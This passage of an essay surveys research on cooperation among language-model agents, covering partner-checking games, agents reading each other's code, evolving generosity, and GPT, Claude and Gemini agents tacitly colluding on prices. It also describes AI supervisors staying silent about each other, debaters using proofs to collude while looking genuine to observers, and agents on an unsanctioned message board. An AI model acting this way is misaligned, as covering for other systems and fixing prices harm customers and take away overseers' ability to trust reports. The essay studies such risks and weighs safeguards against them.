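As D went on giving correct answers, the models gradually checked less, but most did not come down to the level they reached with a D that had never failed. The models also aimed more of their checks at D when its errors were close together. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D was wrong in the first two games, and 24% when the two errors were four games apart. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks barely differed, so the spacing mainly affected whom the models checked. A dishonest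 partner could therefore attract fewer checks by spreading out its cheating.

But D had nothing to gain from its errors, so the game measures whether models learn how competent a partner is. This is easier than learning whether a partner would cheat if it stood to gain.

### Why constant checking lost

Gemini Flash had the lowest score in all six conditions, between 0.69 and 1.17 coins per agent. GPT-5.1 had the highest in all six, from 3.80 coins when D was reliable to 2.60 when D failed in the first three games.

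In the conditions where D made errors, Flash's three agents made a total of 5.6 checks per game, which cost each agent nearly 2 of its 4 coins. They lost more by hesitating to volunteer: only 44% of them survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's agents, and 99% of the deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. An agent with 2.1 coins left and a 44% chance of surviving can expect about 0.9 coins, close to what Flash's agents scored.

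The game is designed to penalize hesitation. Flash's caution might be the best policy where waiting does little harm and a single wrong answer is disastrous. The ranking of the other models depended on how often D failed. Gemini Pro scored 3.79 with a reliable D, almost as much as GPT-5.1, but only 1.92 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet's score fell much less, from 3.08 to 2.71. An owner choosing between these models would need to know how reliable the agent's partners are likely to be.

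Language-model agents have also accepted instructions from other agents that they refuse when people give them. A model that checks its teammates' arithmetic sensibly may therefore still trust them too much in other ways.

### Models that write programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 88% of the programs when their class names were uninformative, and for 84% when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code.

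Suppose an agent cooperates only with programs it judges to be cooperative, and it judges both cooperative and uncooperative programs correctly 84% of the time. It then cooperates with 84% of the cooperative programs and 16% of the uncooperative ones. The difference of 0.68 is about twice the 1/3 needed to make cooperation worthwhile. But these programs came from a public library, and their authors were not trying to mislead a reader.

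In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten successive matches of ten rounds each. From the second match on, each agent could first read the program its partner had used in the previous match. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive agents often used feints, but they did not do much better than their opponents. Agents of all kinds generally earned most against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to exploitation.

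The programs examined their partner's code mostly in the first match. After that, the agents adapted by rewriting their own programs between matches, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple rules such as copying the partner's last move. In a ten-round match, such rules can sustain cooperation even if neither program reads the other's code. The experiment is good evidence that models can understand and write conditional strategies, but weak evidence that reading code made them cooperate.

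Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix of agents. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take coins at the other player's expense, the agents that simply maximised their score always took over.

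### Cooperation over generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an experiment on whether cooperation can develop in a group whose members never meet twice. Twelve agents each start with 10 units.

In every round, a donor can give some of its units to a partner, who receives twice that amount. The donor sees what the partner gave in its last turn as donor, and what earlier recipients in the chain gave in theirs. After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survive, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continues for ten generations.

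Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed cooperation in three of five runs, while Gemini 1.5 Flash made little progress and GPT-4o became less generous. All three models are now long out of date. In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave away 50–54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid mutual defection. Five runs are too few to establish this, but if true, it would matter to anyone trying to start a community of agents.

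Donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of their partner's units. Having this option helped Claude's groups, which almost never used it. Gemini's agents punished their partners in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer units. A mechanism that supports cooperation among some agents can therefore be harmful among others.

### The same trust can serve collusion

Vallinder and Hughes end by asking how to build agents that cooperate when this benefits society but refuse to collude against people. The main objection to making machines trustworthy to each other is that it can also help them collude. A bond, a proof or a shared inspector works whatever the agents have agreed to do. It can hold two banks to an agreement to share fraud patterns, or two sellers to an agreement to keep prices high for their customers.

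The same problem arises when one AI system supervises another. Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting means reporting the other system. Each system does best if it reports the other and the other stays silent, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting. The people who rely on the reports want both systems to report, so anything that helps the systems cooperate by staying silent makes the supervision worse.

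In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### High prices without an agreement

Researchers have measured collusion most carefully in simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit. It saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, but could not communicate with its rival. The product cost 1 to make. At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.93.

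The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. One included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more. Agents set prices above the competitive level with both prompts, but with the profitability prompt they set higher prices and earned total profits close to a monopolist's. In a 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

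The agents seem to set high prices partly to avoid a price war. In the plans they wrote for themselves, 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned price wars were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers restarted runs from earlier points, with an agent's plan replaced by a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agents set substantially higher prices than they had originally.

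*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the experiment to four firms and four models, each the cheapest its developer offered. Each firm earns 0.08 per round if all charge the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 if all charge the monopoly price of 2.05. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and each of the others earns 0.08. By the formula for repeated dealing, the threat of a permanent return to competitive prices can deter such a cut if firms give profit in the next round at least a little more than half the weight of profit in the present one.

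The table shows some of the results after 200 rounds. On the profit scale, 0 is the competitive level and 100 is the monopoly level. On the customer scale, 0 is how well customers do under monopoly and 100 is how well they do under competition.

| Models running the four firms | Average price | Firms' profit | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79 | 21 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72 | −19 |
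| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24 | 76 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15 | −11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92 | −1 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2 | 94 |

The GPT agents earned little because their prices drifted so high that many customers bought nothing. Mixing models does not reliably protect customers. The market with one agent of each model was close to competitive, but the market with Gemini and Claude was the most profitable for the firms. Across all the mixed markets, profits were not significantly lower than in the single-model markets.

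Some of these high prices may not be collusion. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents lowered their own price only about one time in five in the round after a rival undercut them, which is a weak threat. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, where every Gemini agent had opened, even though each firm earned less than half the competitive profit at that price. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Inertia therefore explains part of the result. Customers pay the same price whether or not the firms are colluding, and Lee cites similar evidence from real markets. In a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

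None of the agents in these experiments could read another's code, prove anything about it or sign a contract, so preventing agents from verifying each other would not prevent this kind of collusion. The objection depends on how much worse verification would make it.

### What stronger proofs would add

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argues in *Proof of Collusion* that stronger proofs would let very different AIs collude. One proposal for supervising advanced AI is to have two systems debate and point out flaws in each other's arguments. It assumes that systems with different goals will not cover for each other. But cooperation through Löb's theorem does not require similar goals or designs, only code that each side can read and trust. Two debaters could proceed as follows:

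1. They negotiate a joint plan.
2. Each analyses its own neural network and proves that it will keep to the plan.
3. Each converts this proof, which is probably enormous, into a form that the other can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits.
4. They use zero-knowledge methods to keep the rest of their workings secret.

To the people watching, the debate could still look genuine.

Gietelink Oldenziel says that the argument has gaps. Nisan Stiennon objects that an AI could write a cooperative program, prove that it cooperates, and then ignore that program and defect. To rule this out, the AIs would have to show which program they are actually running, probably using secure hardware. People make and own that hardware, so they would have some chance to refuse.

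Another reply is that proofs about neural networks are too difficult to arrive in time to affect the dangerous period, and that anyone who had them could also make AI much safer. This is a good reply for large models, since nobody can yet prove that one is honest. It is weaker for price collusion, because a few lines of ordinary code can set a price. Two sellers could each publish a DupocBot that charges the monopoly price if it can prove that the other will, and the competitive price otherwise. Neither would need to build a track record or threaten a price war. The risk is therefore most immediate in narrow, repetitive decisions like pricing, where proofs about agents are already practical.

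### Protecting people outside the agreement

One reply to the objection is to make the specification cover third parties. For example, a regulator could require a seller's agent to refuse any arrangement that raises prices for customers.

Writing the clause into an agent's instructions is not enough. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the two-firm experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the prompt about profitability. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the agents averaged 0.57. Warning them that someone was monitoring the market reduced the average to 0.24, and deducting damages from their profits, in proportion to how much and how long they had overcharged, reduced it to 0.08. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level pushed prices below the new competitive level. Each figure comes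 from only seven runs, but Lee describes a similar result by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who found that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

Enforcement can also penalize honest sellers. To calculate damages, a regulator has to know the competitive price, which is easy in a simulation but hard in a real market. If sellers' costs rise and the regulator doesn't notice, an honest price increase looks like collusion. Even in Garra's simulation, agents with the other prompt lost 1.6% of their gross profit to damages, although on average they charged slightly less than the competitive price. Adding a seller avoids these calculations, but someone has to run that seller as a real business.

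A more general clause would have agents check every agreement for harm to outsiders, and such checks make mistakes. Suppose agents propose 1,000 agreements, each worth 2 units to each of the two sides, and 50 of them would harm outsiders. A check that blocks 80% of the harmful agreements and wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless ones stops 40 harmful and 95 harmless agreements. The two sides together lose 4 units per blocked agreement, or 540 in total. The check is therefore worth having only if the 40 harmful agreements would have done more than 13.5 units of harm to outsiders on average.

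### Showing agreements to principals

Principals could also insist on seeing what their agents agree to. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that programs suit this well because people can inspect and test a submitted program in a way they cannot inspect a model's weights. This would help a company whose AI supervisor had agreed to stay silent about another system. But the owners of colluding sellers profit from the high prices, so protecting customers would require a regulator or a customers' representative to see the programs as well.

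In the pricing experiments, there was no agreement that could serve as evidence of collusion. A reviewer could read the agents' written plans instead, but these can mislead. Lee found that DeepSeek's plans and notes mentioned collusion in 34% of entries and Claude's in 21%, although markets run by Claude were far more collusive. A regulator that searched for such mentions would mostly have investigated the less collusive sellers.

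Human review also takes time. Suppose that in the example a perfect reviewer costs 1 unit per agreement. All 950 harmless agreements go ahead and yield 3,800 units, or 2,800 after paying 1,000 for the reviews. But agreements worth less than a review costs would no longer be worth making, and very small agreements are among the main things automatic contracting is supposed to make possible. Reviewing only 1% of agreements would cost much less, but by the formula for bonds, the penalty for a harmful agreement would have to be more than 100 times what the agents gained from it.

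Review would also reduce privacy. Two banks that use zero-knowledge proofs to hide their methods from each other would have to reveal more to a reviewer, who could leak the information.

### Limiting what agents learn about each other

Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers of systems for supervising AI should control what the agents can learn about one another. Their simulations support this, since a small reduction in transparency could turn full cooperation into mutual defection. But it does so whether the cooperation is harmful or useful. In the example, agents that knew nothing about each other might make none of the 1,000 agreements.

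The table compares the policies by the agents' total gain, minus any harm to outsiders and the cost of reviews.

| Policy | Harmless agreements lost | Total if each harmful agreement costs outsiders 10 | Total if it costs 50 | Total if it costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 3,500 | 1,500 | −16,000 |
| Automatic check | 95 | 3,360 | 2,960 | −540 |
| Perfect review | 0 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
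| No information | 950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these figures, keeping agents ignorant of each other is better than the automatic check only if a harmful agreement makes outsiders worse off by more than 346 units. Keeping agents ignorant is never better than a perfect review, but no real reviewer is perfect.

A designer can preserve most useful cooperation by restricting information only between agents that have no good reason to cooperate. For example, a company that uses one model to look for faults in another's work can hide which model did the work and block private messages between the two, while still letting suppliers inspect its purchasing agents.

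But some information is hard to withhold. Two copies of the same model may guess that they are dealing with a copy, and similarity alone can be enough to support cooperation. Using different models for the two jobs would make that guess less likely to be right. Sellers' prices are even harder to hide, because customers need to see them and a rival's agent can pose as a customer.
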